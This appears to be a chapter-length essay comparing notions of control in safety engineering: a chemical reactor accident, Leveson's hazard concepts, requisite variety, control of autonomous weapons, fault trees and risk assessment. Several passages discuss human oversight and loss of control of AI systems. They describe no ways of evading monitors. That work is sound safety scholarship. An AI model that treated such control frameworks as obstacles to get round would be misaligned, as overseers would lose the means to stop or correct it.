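# Technical and Socio-Technical Notions of Control: Accidents or Hazards, Components or Whole Systems

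## Accidents, hazards, components and emergent properties

Technical and socio-technical control are two ways of keeping a dangerous system, such as a chemical plant, a railway or an aircraft, from doing harm. In technical control, engineers choose sound parts, test them, and add devices that shut the machinery down when something goes wrong. Socio-technical control also covers the operators, managers, companies and regulators around the machinery. Engineers, safety scientists, sociologists and lawyers disagree about how far each can prevent harm, and much of the disagreement is about what to control. A fairly small accident at a British chemical plant illustrates most of these difficulties.

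### The batch reactor

A computer controlled the plant's batch reactor. It regulated the flow of catalyst, which speeds up the reaction and so the release of heat, and the flow of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which carries the heat away. The designers had programmed the computer to respond to a fault anywhere in the plant by leaving every control where it was and sounding an alarm.

One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left the controls at their current settings. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The operators investigated the alarm and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted, and the contents of the reactor had gone into the atmosphere.

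Trevor Kletz, who wrote for staff at the chemical company ICI, reported the case in the October 1981 safety newsletter *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (Institution of Chemical Engineers, IChemE), though the plant belonged to another company. The story owes much of its later use to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses it to attack the belief that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), the latter a chemical engineer, give the same account in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*. In both tellings, every part, including the software, worked as specified, but together the parts produced a dangerous state.

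That is slightly too strong. A signal that reads low when the oil is fine looks very much like a failure, and a perfect oil sensor would have prevented the release that day. But it would not have made the plant safe. If the gearbox really had been short of oil at the same point in the batch, the computer would still have held the water at the same low rate, and the reactor would have overheated. Any other fault that triggered the blanket instruction at that moment would have had the same result.

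Kletz blamed "faults of analysis". The company had carried out a hazard and operability type study, in which a team goes through a plant asking what would follow from each departure from normal running. But the team treated the computer as a black box, assuming it would do what they wanted without their needing to know how. Kletz advised asking precisely what the computer will do for every deviation (less flow, more temperature, loss of a signal and so on), what the consequences will be, and whether the computer needs different instructions or an independent back-up. He disliked blanket instructions, whether to computers or to people, because the right response to a fault during start-up may be the wrong one later in the batch.

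### Failure, reliability and safety

A component is any part of a system that someone can describe and test alone, such as a valve, a sensor or a program. It fails when it does not do what its specification requires, so failure depends on what somebody wrote down or assumed beforehand. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Neither the reactor's control program nor its relief valve had failed either. The program met its specification, which was bad, and the valve opened when the pressure got too high, as it was designed to, and let the chemicals out.

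Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. A manufacturer can work out the reliability of a valve on a test bench without knowing which plant will buy it. (Leveson admits in a footnote that this simplifies a little, since heat or magnetic interference from the surroundings can change how reliable a part is.)

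Safety is an emergent property of a whole system. It comes from how the parts interact, so no one can judge it from one part alone. For example, an automatic door that opens on request helps people escape from a burning office building. If the same door were fitted to a train, a passenger could open it between stations at full speed. The door is equally reliable in both places, but no one can say whether it is safe without knowing where it will be installed.

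Leveson illustrates emergent properties with the shape of an apple, which biologists can eventually explain from its cells, although no cell has that shape. Safety at the reactor likewise depended on a relationship between two valves, because enough cooling water had to flow whenever catalyst went in. An engineer could therefore inspect each valve separately and find nothing wrong even if the reactor was unsafe.

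A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, like a plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. It can also be safe but unreliable, like a railway signal that breaks down every week but always turns red when it does. The breakdowns delay passengers without hurting them. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe.

### What makes a state a hazard

An accident, or loss, is an unplanned event that causes harm the people concerned find unacceptable. Besides death and injury, Leveson counts damage to property, pollution and the loss of a mission. In her example of a proposed spacecraft for exploring an icy moon, one listed accident was that microbes carried from Earth might lead a later mission to announce that it had found native life. Under Leveson's definition, the reactor release is an accident if the company, its customers, its neighbours or the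 authorities find it unacceptable. It might not be one under a definition limited to casualties, since Kletz mentions none.

A hazard comes earlier. Leveson defines it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". She also writes it as a formula:

Hazard + Environmental conditions ⇒ Accident (loss)

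The environment here means whatever lies outside the system's boundary, and Leveson advises drawing that boundary around the things the designers can influence. The designers of a chemical plant can do a lot to keep toxic gas inside the pipes, but they can't control the wind. Escaped gas may drift over empty fields and harm nobody, or drift over a town and kill people, but the designers have the same control over both events. Under the "worst-case" condition, the escape is a hazard if it would cause a loss with the wind blowing towards people, however rarely it blows that way. A release that happens to hurt nobody is then an incident, and the lack of harm isn't evidence that the plant is safe. The condition also allows for later changes in the environment, since a company may build its plant far from any houses and people may then move closer for jobs or cheap land.

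What counts as the hazard depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. For the plant's designers, it may be an uncontrolled release. A local government considers a larger system that includes planning law and evacuation, so it can treat houses beside the plant as part of the hazard. Similarly, in the reactor example, if the release itself counts as the loss, the hazard is the earlier state in which the reactor contains catalyst but has too little cooling.

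Read literally, the definition is too broad. Any aircraft in flight will crash in a bad enough storm, so flying would be a hazard, yet an air traffic control system cannot keep every aircraft on the ground. Leveson therefore adds a practical restriction that a hazard should be a state the system never has to be in to do its job. For air traffic control, that means two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation, rather than two aircraft in the air. The restriction matters even more for the looser wording in Leveson (2026), *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, which defines a hazardous state as one in which a loss can occur under some conditions, because almost any state would fit that definition.

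A list of hazards therefore always contains some judgement. Leveson says that no tool exists for finding hazards, so the work takes people who know the field, and that there is no right or wrong set, only one that the system's stakeholders agree they must avoid. The definition does distinguish hazards from failures, since a part can fail and leave the system in a safe state, and a hazard can arise even when every part meets its specification.

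### The computer and the people around it

In a control loop, a controller acts on a process, receives feedback about its state, and acts again. The controller may be a machine or a person. Leveson lists four things it needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state and how it will respond.

The computer at the reactor was running such a loop until the signal came in. Its instructions then made it stop adjusting the water, whatever happened in the reactor. The operators now had to notice the trouble and act, but they had gone to look at a gearbox because of the alarm. Their model of the plant, in Leveson's sense, included an oil problem but not the cooling problem. Control through the operators was also slow, because they had to find out that the signal was false before they could turn to anything else, and the reaction continued in the meantime.

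Once the operators are included, the reactor and its computer are part of a socio-technical system, which consists of machines, people, organisations and rules considered together. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies the idea to artificial intelligence in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which defines a socio-technical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The reactor system had all of these too, since it included the operators, the team that studied the hazards without opening the black box, and the company that accepted the study. Dobbe, following Leveson, holds that limits on a system's behaviour can come from its physical design, from company or government rules, or from a culture in which staff report problems early. On that view, the valve was only one of several places from which the company could have controlled the reactor.

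### Two questions

If the company now wants to do better, it has to decide whether to work on individual accidents or on hazards. Working on the accident means preventing a repeat of the release, which might require only fixing the false oil signal. People in aviation call this habit "fly-fix-fly". Working on the hazard means looking for every way the reactor could end up with catalyst and too little cooling, including ways nobody has yet seen.

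The company also has to decide whether to work on components or on emergent properties. It can buy better sensors and valves and test each one more thoroughly, or it can work on how the valves, the program, the operators and the managers affect one another, because the plant's safety comes from those interactions.

People tend to conflate the choice between accidents and hazards with the choice between components and whole systems. Leveson does this when she urges engineers to concentrate on preventing hazards instead of eliminating failures, because hazards belong to the first choice and failures, which happen to components, belong to the second. A company can make the two choices separately, and all four combinations are familiar practices.

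| | Work on components | Work on emergent properties |
|---|---|---|
| **Respond to individual accidents** | Replace a part that failed | Reform an organisation after a disaster |
| **Prevent hazards** | Fit a fail-safe interlock | Design constraints for the whole system in advance |

Replacing the faulty oil sensor is the simplest case. It is cheap, and it removes one trigger out of many.

An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. One at the reactor might keep the catalyst valve shut until the cooling water is flowing at the full rate, and also keep it shut if the interlock itself loses power. A false oil signal would then have frozen the water flow at a high rate instead of a low one. The interlock addresses the hazard, since the engineer who fits it need not know which fault will come next, but it is also a component that must be specified, tested and maintained.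 It sits near the edge of its cell because engineers must understand how water and catalyst interact before they can design it. Fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, also addresses hazards through components. Engineers can draw the tree before anything has gone wrong, and its branches are mostly component failures.

Organisational reform usually follows a disaster. In 2005 an explosion struck BP's refinery at Texas City. Investigators could point to malfunctioning sensors and stuck valves, but Leveson stresses that the company had put off maintenance and had not acted on serious risks found in its audits, and that its culture discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. A company that changes such things afterwards is working on the whole organisation, but it is still responding to an accident,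 and its reforms may well address that accident without preventing the next one.

Designing constraints in advance is the most demanding approach for people. For train doors, Leveson would have the designers specify, before they build anything, that the doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, and that passengers must be able to open them anywhere in an emergency. These requirements conflict, and it is much cheaper to discover that on paper than after the doors are built. Leveson's accident model STAMP and the hazard analysis method built on it, STPA, aim to control hazards across the whole system through constraints designed in advance.

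One investigation can touch several of the cells. In the same IChemE newsletter, Kletz describes a small fire that broke out while workers were burning seized bolts off a pump. A spark set light to a drain about a metre away, which someone had covered with a polythene sheet. Kletz compares the inquiry to peeling an onion. The outer layer is the recommendation to cover drains properly, with flameproof sheets sealed at the edges. He then asks why the bolts had to be burned off, when a suitable lubricant might have kept them from seizing. Next he turns to the managers. The works instructions already called for flameproof sheets, but everyone had drifted into using polythene because it was cheaper, and the managers had either approved this, ignored it or never noticed. Only one of his questions, whether access to the pump had to be so bad, concerns the design of the plant, and he asked it after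 the fire.

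## What different disciplines mean by control

The designers, operators and managers of the batch reactor could each have claimed to control it, though none of them kept it cool. The designers had programmed the computer, the operators could step in when an alarm sounded, and the managers could tell the operators what to do. They would have meant different things by "control", as engineers, soldiers, lawyers and management scholars still do. Asking who controls what, when and by what means helps to compare these meanings.

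### Control theory and cybernetics

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a process in or near a desired state. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, applies the same ideas to animals and organisations as well as machines. In both fields the controller acts on the state of a process for as long as the process runs.

A person in a shower meets all four conditions for control that Leveson takes from this tradition. The bather wants water at a comfortable temperature (the goal condition), can turn the taps (action), can feel the water (observability) and knows roughly what turning a tap will do (model). In an unfamiliar hotel, the model tends to be the weak point. Hot water may take ten seconds to come down the pipe, so the bather feels no change, turns the tap further and gets scalded. Industrial plants have similar delays. A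 valve may respond late to a command, the process may take time to react, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals.

Leveson traces many accidents to a controller with a false model of the process it controls. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing the car deck doors were shut. On Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, the software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the descent engines too early.

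Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, give much the same four conditions, with a "preference relation" in place of the goal. They divide a system's possible states into safe states, unsafe states and states whose safety is undetermined. State control keeps the system in the safe states, and transition control returns it to them after it has left. At the reactor, an interlock on the catalyst valve would be state control, while an emergency supply of cooling water would be transition control, because it would act once the hazard existed but before the release.

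Wahlström and Rollenhagen, who draw on experience at the energy company Vattenfall, also apply the scheme to organisations. Society controls companies through laws, companies control plants through policies and management systems, and auditors look for deviations that need correcting. Safety cannot be the only preference at any of these levels, since a company also has to make something and pay for it. They add that the conditions are necessary but don't guarantee safety, because there may always be a sequence of events that nobody has thought of.

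A controller can also meet all four conditions and simply be too weak. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), explained this with the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states something can take. In its simplest form the law is a piece of arithmetic:

Number of outcomes ≥ Number of disturbances ÷ Number of responses

Suppose the air outside a house can be 0, −5, −10, −15, −20 or −25 °C, and the heater has two settings, which make the house 20 or 35 degrees warmer than the air outside. However the owner chooses between them, the house will have at least three different temperatures over the winter (20, 15 and 10 °C, for instance), because six disturbances divided by two responses is three. The owner needs six settings to keep the house at 20 °C throughout.

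Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also use heating as their example. A heater that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, since somebody may have configured a powerful heater never to run at full power. The reactor's computer lacked variety in operation. It could set the water valve to many positions, but its instructions allowed only one response to any fault signal, which was to leave everything alone. Kletz's dislike of blanket instructions fits Ashby's law.

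Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that passive buffering also reduces variety, so the common summary of the law, "only variety can destroy variety", goes too far. The same page gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. In the house example, thick insulation would make cold and very cold days feel much the same indoors, so a heater with fewer settings would do. The arithmetic above assumes that, with any one setting, different weather always produces a different indoor temperature, and insulation weakens that assumption.

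Buffering helps explain an odd use of "control" in Leveson's writing. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost after hot gas escaped from a joint in a booster rocket, and Leveson writes that the O-ring, a seal in that joint, was "used to control the hazard". An O-ring has no goal, sensor or model, so it meets none of the conditions except, on a loose reading, the ability to act. But the people who chose it had a goal and a model, and others received reports of damaged seals from earlier flights. For Leveson, to control something is to impose constraints on how it can behave. A seal, a procedure or a review before launch can do that, and all of them can belong to what Leveson calls the safety control structure.

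### Power over people

In military and political writing, control usually means authority over someone. Philosophers and computer scientists who write about autonomous weapons have had to combine this sense with the engineering one, because they worry that a weapon may kill the wrong people and that nobody will be accountable.

Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish three perspectives on control. From the engineering perspective, control is a feedback loop that compares a system's output with its goal and reduces the difference. From what they call the socio-technical perspective, control is one agent's power to influence what another does, through means such as regulations, sanctions and political instructions. The governance perspective concerns the institutions that supervise those agents and can hold them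 to account.

Each kind of control can operate before, during or after the use of a weapon, which gives nine combinations. Verdiesen and colleagues fill them in with instruments that the Dutch armed forces use.

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | Targeting process | Evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| **Socio-technical** | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, sent to prosecutors |
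| **Engineering** | Setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Feedback that guides some missiles | Assessment of the damage |

The grid is most useful for finding gaps. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can call it back after launch. A commander can set the criteria beforehand and write a report afterwards, but the middle cell is empty because no person controls the weapon's particular actions. The cell above it also has a weakness, since the armed forces run the targeting process themselves and no independent institution monitors it.

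The empty middle cell is less specific to autonomous weapons than it looks. Verdiesen and colleagues note that most existing weapons are "fire-and-forget", with no feedback once launched. A gunner cannot recall an ordinary shell either, but decides where it will go before firing, whereas an autonomous weapon's target is still undecided at launch.

They also found a broken feedback loop at the top of the grid. Lessons from a national evaluation seldom reach the next mandate, partly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government evaluates the mission. In control theory terms, the government can observe the result but has little power to act on it.

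Verdiesen and colleagues use "socio-technical" for the middle row, where one agent has power over another, while Dobbe and Leveson use it for the whole system of machines, people and institutions, which includes all three rows. Leveson wants such a system's hazards to be controlled, no matter who or what controls them. A manager can have complete power over a workforce without controlling any hazard. As far as the accounts of the reactor show, nobody disobeyed an order. An interlock can control a hazard even when nobody has power over anyone else.

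Campaigners and diplomats often ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons, which is another sense of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it. Neither condition requires an operator to steer the weapon, so a system could satisfy both even if the middle cell of the grid were empty.

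### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence often call for "human oversight", and it isn't obvious how oversight differs from control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, borrow a distinction from research on company boards, where control means being able to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

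They build on this to define control of AI as the use of technical or managerial means, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or belongs to policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid them next time. Control covers four of the nine cells in Verdiesen and colleagues' grid, namely the engineering and socio-technical rows before and during use.

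The distinction is less clear than that suggests. Manheim and Homewood count as oversight both red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, and real-time monitoring by a person who can intervene. They explain that oversight of this kind can prevent harm only by triggering some control. Finding a flaw prevents no harm until someone fixes it, and an alarm is of little use to a person who cannot stop the system.

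*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The participants defined human oversight as monitoring tasks that AI supports and intervening in them, typically while the system is running. An effective overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Apart from self-control, which a simple controller such as a thermostat doesn't need, these requirements are close to the action, observability, model and goal conditions.

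The European Union's AI Act uses the word in a similar way. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use, by someone who can intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. A company that only reviewed such a system every quarter would therefore be breaking the law.

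Whichever word people use, their options depend on how fast harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it. Manheim and Homewood cite a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for a person to supervise, so engineers have to build in the limits beforehand. Banks can sometimes discover a fraud and reverse the payment after it has gone through.

### The inspector on the production line

Manheim and Homewood use a factory to illustrate the choice of system boundary. An automated line makes a product, and a human inspector at the end passes or rejects each item. One drawing shows the line as a complete system, with the inspector outside it providing oversight and remedying its mistakes. The other shows the line and the inspector as one socio-technical system with a human in the loop, where the inspector's work is part of how the system controls its output.

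The machines, the inspector and the rejected items are the same in both. But Manheim and Homewood hold that the choice between them can affect how managers run the line, so it is not purely a matter of notation.

Suppose the line makes 1,000 kettles a day, ten of them with a fault that could electrocute someone, and the inspector catches nine. The managers then double the speed of the line. The machines are as reliable as before, so they now make 20 dangerous kettles a day, but the inspector has half as long to check each kettle and catches only 14 of the dangerous ones. Managers who treat the line as a system by itself may see nothing wrong, because its fault rate is still 1%, but if they include the inspector, they will find that six dangerous kettles leave the factory each day instead of one.

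That seems to favour the larger boundary, which is the right one for judging the danger to customers. The narrower boundary is also useful, because managers who count only what leaves the factory may be content with one bad kettle a day and never ask why the machines make ten. They may also come to treat the inspector as one more station on the line and hurry the inspector along with the rest, even though the inspector's value depends on being free to reject kettles. And neither the inspector nor the customer figures will protect a worker who tests a live kettle halfway down the line.

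A boundary can also go out of date. Manheim and Homewood consider a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over when heavy rain blinds its sensors. If a family starts using the car to carry unaccompanied children, the system has lost a component, even though the car itself hasn't changed.

The same choice comes up inside an AI system. Some language models reason before they answer, which can filter out unacceptable answers. Manheim and Homewood draw the boundary around the whole process, so they count this filtering as control during operation. If an unacceptable answer still gets through, control has failed, which is different from having no control at all.

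### Setting goals as well as reaching them

In all the engineering definitions, somebody has already chosen the goal. Chin and colleagues think that choosing the goal is half of what people mean by being in control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result isn't inevitable. By this definition, a person can't control the sunrise, which will happen anyway, or whether they win the lottery if they play fairly.

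Their other reason for rejecting purely engineering definitions is that much of the world was never engineered. They accept that such definitions may work well in a nuclear power plant, but a schoolteacher can be in control of a class, and a political party of a country, without the physical means those definitions assume. They also find the military and managerial definitions too closely tied to those fields.

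Chin and colleagues set four requirements:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the situation, makes a decision and intervenes.
- The system must have requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

The control loop covers most of what Leveson's four conditions do. A thermostat can meet those conditions, but it is not in control in this new sense because a person chose its target temperature.

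The alignment requirement matters most when the parts are people. In one example, a delivery company wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time. It cannot steer every truck, so it plans routes, sets rules and pays bonuses, and the drivers decide how to drive. If bad weather closes a road, the company has to set a new goal, such as sending the parcels another way or cancelling the delivery. It can be in control of its deliveries without controlling every movement of its drivers. Drivers with more freedom have more variety, meaning they can deal with more kinds of trouble on the road, but they also have more opportunities to pursue their own aims.

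Chin and colleagues wrote with AI in mind, and on their definition people could lose control of what they care about without any AI system gaining it. The definition is awkward for safety, though, because a company that reliably meets its delivery targets by overworking its drivers is fully in control of that goal, while its trucks may still endanger everyone else on the road. They allow for this by insisting on asking who is in control and at what level. Someone who wants to prevent accidents also has to ask whether avoiding the hazard is one of the goals.

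### Which differences matter

| Sense of control | Who controls | What they control | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | A person or device in a feedback loop | The state of a process | While it runs | Sensing and correcting |
| Leveson | Designers, operators, managers, regulators | Hazards | From design onwards | Constraints, including physical barriers |
| Verdiesen and colleagues, socio-technical | Whoever has power over an agent | That agent's behaviour | Before, during and after | Orders, rules, sanctions |
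| Verdiesen and colleagues, governance | Institutions | The conduct of the agents they supervise | Mostly before and after | Mandates and reviews |
| Manheim and Homewood | Developers and operators | Failures of a system | Before and during | Built-in limits, human intervention |
| Chin and colleagues | Whoever sets the goals | Whether those goals come about | Continually | Control loops, variety, aligned goals |

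Some of these differences are only in wording. An engineer loses nothing by saying "preference relation" instead of "goal". Calling a person with a stop button a controller or an overseer makes no difference on the factory floor if the button works and there is time to press it. The choice of word can still matter in a contract or a court, so anyone who writes a rule should say what the person must be able to do, and when.

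The difference between power over people and control of hazards changes what a company would do. After the reactor accident, managers who thought of control as authority might have ordered the operators to check the cooling first whenever an alarm sounded. That could help, but only if the operators were quick enough. Managers who wanted to control the hazard would start from the constraint on catalyst and cooling water and look for the best way to enforce it. They might still give the order, but they would probably also rewrite the program or fit an interlock.

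Timing also matters in practice, because a bank can reverse a payment after a review, but a review cannot bring back escaped gas or a launched missile. Where the system's boundary is drawn matters too, because it determines whether anyone considers the inspector before speeding up the line.

The power to change goals matters most when the existing instructions are wrong, as the reactor computer's were.

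## The technical view: reliable components and calculated risk

A company that wants better control of its reactor could buy a second cooling pump, a better valve, a new oil sensor, or a week of someone's time to read through the computer's instructions, but it probably can't afford all four and has to decide which to buy first. Reliability engineers and risk analysts have a well-developed method for choosing. They test components, count how often each one fails, calculate which combinations of failures would cause a disaster, and recommend spending the money where it most reduces the chance of disaster.

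They also have good reasons for studying failure instead of success. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) point out that everyone can agree on whether a new aircraft has crashed, while people may disagree over whether one that is fast but carries too little is a success. In practice there are also fewer ways to fail than to succeed. Engineers on Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, got an overview of the whole system by analysing only three unwanted events, including accidental ignition of the motor.

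### One failure at a time

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. An analyst lists them, writes down the ways each can fail (its failure modes), estimates how often each mode occurs, and works out how it would affect the system.

Stamatelatos and colleagues take the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In a parts count, the crudest method, the analyst assumes that any failure disables the whole system and adds the two chances to get 2 in 1,000. FMEA improves on this by distinguishing the ways an amplifier can fail. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes "open", which is harmless because the other keeps working. In 5% it short-circuits and disables the system. The remaining 5% is a mixture of 28 rarer modes, which the analyst pessimistically assumes also disable the system. Only a tenth of failures therefore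 count, and the chance that a single failure disables the system drops to 2 in 10,000. An engineer who sees these figures will work on preventing short circuits first.

Because the method considers failures one at a time, the "open" rows look harmless, even though two open amplifiers would disable the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that a team can end up filling in the form instead of analysing the machine.

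### Working back from the disaster

Fault tree analysis examines how combinations of events can cause an unwanted "top event". The analyst chooses the top event, asks what could immediately cause it, asks the same about each of those causes, and stops at basic events for which there are failure records. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

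Suppose the batch reactor had two cooling pumps, either of which could supply enough water alone, and that both fed the condenser through a single valve. (The published accounts don't describe the pumps, and all the reactor numbers below are made up.) The top event is that no cooling water reaches the condenser. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small", so the analyst shouldn't jump straight to power cuts or burnt-out motors. The immediate causes are that the valve has stuck shut or that no water is reaching the valve. The second of these happens only if pump A and pump B have both failed. With V, A and B for the three failures, + for "or" and × for "and", the tree becomes a line of algebra:

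Loss of cooling = V + (A × B)

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the valve failing alone and both pumps failing together. The valve and pump A failing together is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the valve's failure is enough by itself. Real trees have many more minimal cut sets. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, shows a two-pump system in which each pump can fail in four ways, which already gives 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets.

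The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without numbers. A set with one member is a weak point because that single failure causes the disaster. If a set consists of identical parts, the engineer should ask whether one flaw could disable them all.

### Two pumps

The second pump is an example of redundancy, which means providing more components than the job needs so that the system survives the loss of one. Say that each pump fails to start once in every 1,000 times the plant calls on it. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is

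0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Two ordinary pumps seem to have produced an extraordinarily reliable supply of water.

Identical pumps are rarely that independent, though. They may share a manufacturing defect, the same technician may have installed both wrongly, or moisture may get into both motors. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The most common way to model them is with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect the identical components. If it is 5%, the chance of a shared failure, C, is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Each pump's chance of failing by itself is then 0.00095, and the chance of both doing so independently is about 0.0000009. The total chance of losing both pumps is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, which is about fifty times what it would be if the pumps were fully independent.

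Each pump can now fail by itself (A or B) or through the shared cause (C), so the loss of both pumps is (A + C) × (B + C), which simplifies to C + (A × B). The shared cause is therefore a minimal cut set with one member, like the valve.

It can also change what the company should buy. Suppose the valve sticks shut once in 100,000 times.

| Way of losing the cooling | All failures independent | 5% of pump failures shared |
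|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| Valve sticks shut | 0.000010 | 0.000010 |
| Total | 0.000011 | 0.000061 |

In the first case, the valve accounts for about 90% of the risk, so a better valve is clearly the best purchase. In the second, most of the risk comes from the shared cause. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too, but replacing one pump with a different make might help a lot. Stamatelatos and colleagues make the same point with three redundant components. If only 1% of failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing all three rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

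### From a failure to an accident

Losing the cooling isn't yet an accident. Probabilistic risk assessment, also called quantitative risk assessment, continues as far as the harm. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, describes five steps:

1. Analysts define the outcomes they want to avoid, such as a release of chemicals.
2. They list the disturbances that could lead to those outcomes if nothing stopped them.
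3. They trace the sequences of events from each disturbance to each outcome, with fault trees for the safeguards that might fail on the way.
4. They estimate the probability of each sequence from past experience and expert judgement.
5. They rank the sequences.

One possible sequence at the reactor is that the cooling fails, the operators don't stop the reaction in time, and the relief valve lets the contents out. The probability of each event depends on what has already happened, so the analyst needs the probability that the operators will be too slow given that the cooling has failed. If that is one in ten, and the plant runs 500 batches a year, this sequence should cause a release about once in 330 years (0.000061 × 0.1 × 500 ≈ 0.003 a year). The company can then compare this frequency with those of other sequences.

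Apostolakis, an MIT professor who also advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives some good examples of what this can achieve. Before 1975, nuclear engineers thought that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic if it happened. That year's Reactor Safety Study, the first big assessment of its kind, estimated one such event in every 10,000 to 100,000 years of reactor operation, much more often than they had expected, and showed that the consequences would not always be catastrophic. It also found a way for radioactivity to bypass the containment building that traditional methods had missed. A review group advised the NRC to use such methods more widely, and the NRC then published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

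NASA was slower to adopt quantitative risk assessment. An early Apollo estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so discouraging that the agency largely gave up such calculations until after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. It relied on FMEA and similar methods instead. For the space shuttle's auxiliary power units, these methods produced a list of 313 scenarios, 106 of which went onto a list of critical items. A later quantitative assessment attributed 99% of the calculated probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which weren't on the critical list. A manager can deal with 20 problems much more easily than with 106.

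Stamatelatos and colleagues report that only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree usually contribute much to the probability of the top event. In some applications, companies have cut the resources they spend by as much as 40% without making the top event any more likely. This is a serious argument for calculating risk, since money saved on a valve that hardly affects the risk can pay for precautions that reduce it. But such cuts are safe only to the extent that the tree is complete, because a precaution against an event missing from the tree will look like a waste of money.

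### The accident outside the tree

A second pump would have made no difference on the day of the release. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the water supply had failed or the valve had stuck. The flow was low because the computer left it low. The risk estimates of one in a million and one in 20,000 both omit this cause, and more accurate pump data would not have added it.

Defenders of fault trees can reply that the analyst should have included it. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish failures from the wider class of faults. If an attendant raises a drawbridge at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, because it opened on command, but its opening is a fault and belongs in the tree. They also allow for software and human errors. An analyst could therefore add a branch to the reactor's tree in which the valve passes too little water because the computer commands it to. For that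 to happen, a fault signal must arrive AND the catalyst must have gone in before the water has had time to increase.

An analyst could even assign this branch a probability. Suppose a fault signal arrives once in 200 batches, and the dangerous period takes up a fiftieth of each batch. The chance of a signal arriving during the dangerous period is then 1 in 10,000 per batch, which is higher than for everything else in the tree combined. If the alarm always sends the operators to look at something else, there will be a release about once in 20 years, compared with once in 330 years for the sequence above. The example shows that a tree can represent this kind of accident, and that leaving out the branch could make the total badly misleading. It doesn't prove that the computer was the plant's biggest risk, because different guesses would give a different answer.

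The difficulty is that someone must know about the computer's instruction before drawing the branch. Some common working rules make it less likely that anyone will look. Stamatelatos and colleagues list several that analysts have used to keep trees manageable, while advising readers to check whether each rule suits the problem:

- Stop at the level of major components for which data exist.
- Leave out conditions that the components were not designed for.
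- Leave out errors of commission, in which people do something unforeseen, because there is almost no limit to what they might do.

Analysts also have to cut feedback loops so that a system's failure doesn't appear in the tree as its own cause. A tree also shows the plant at one moment, while the reactor was in danger for only part of each batch. An analyst can draw separate trees for separate phases, but must first recognise that the phases differ.

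### Looking for deviations

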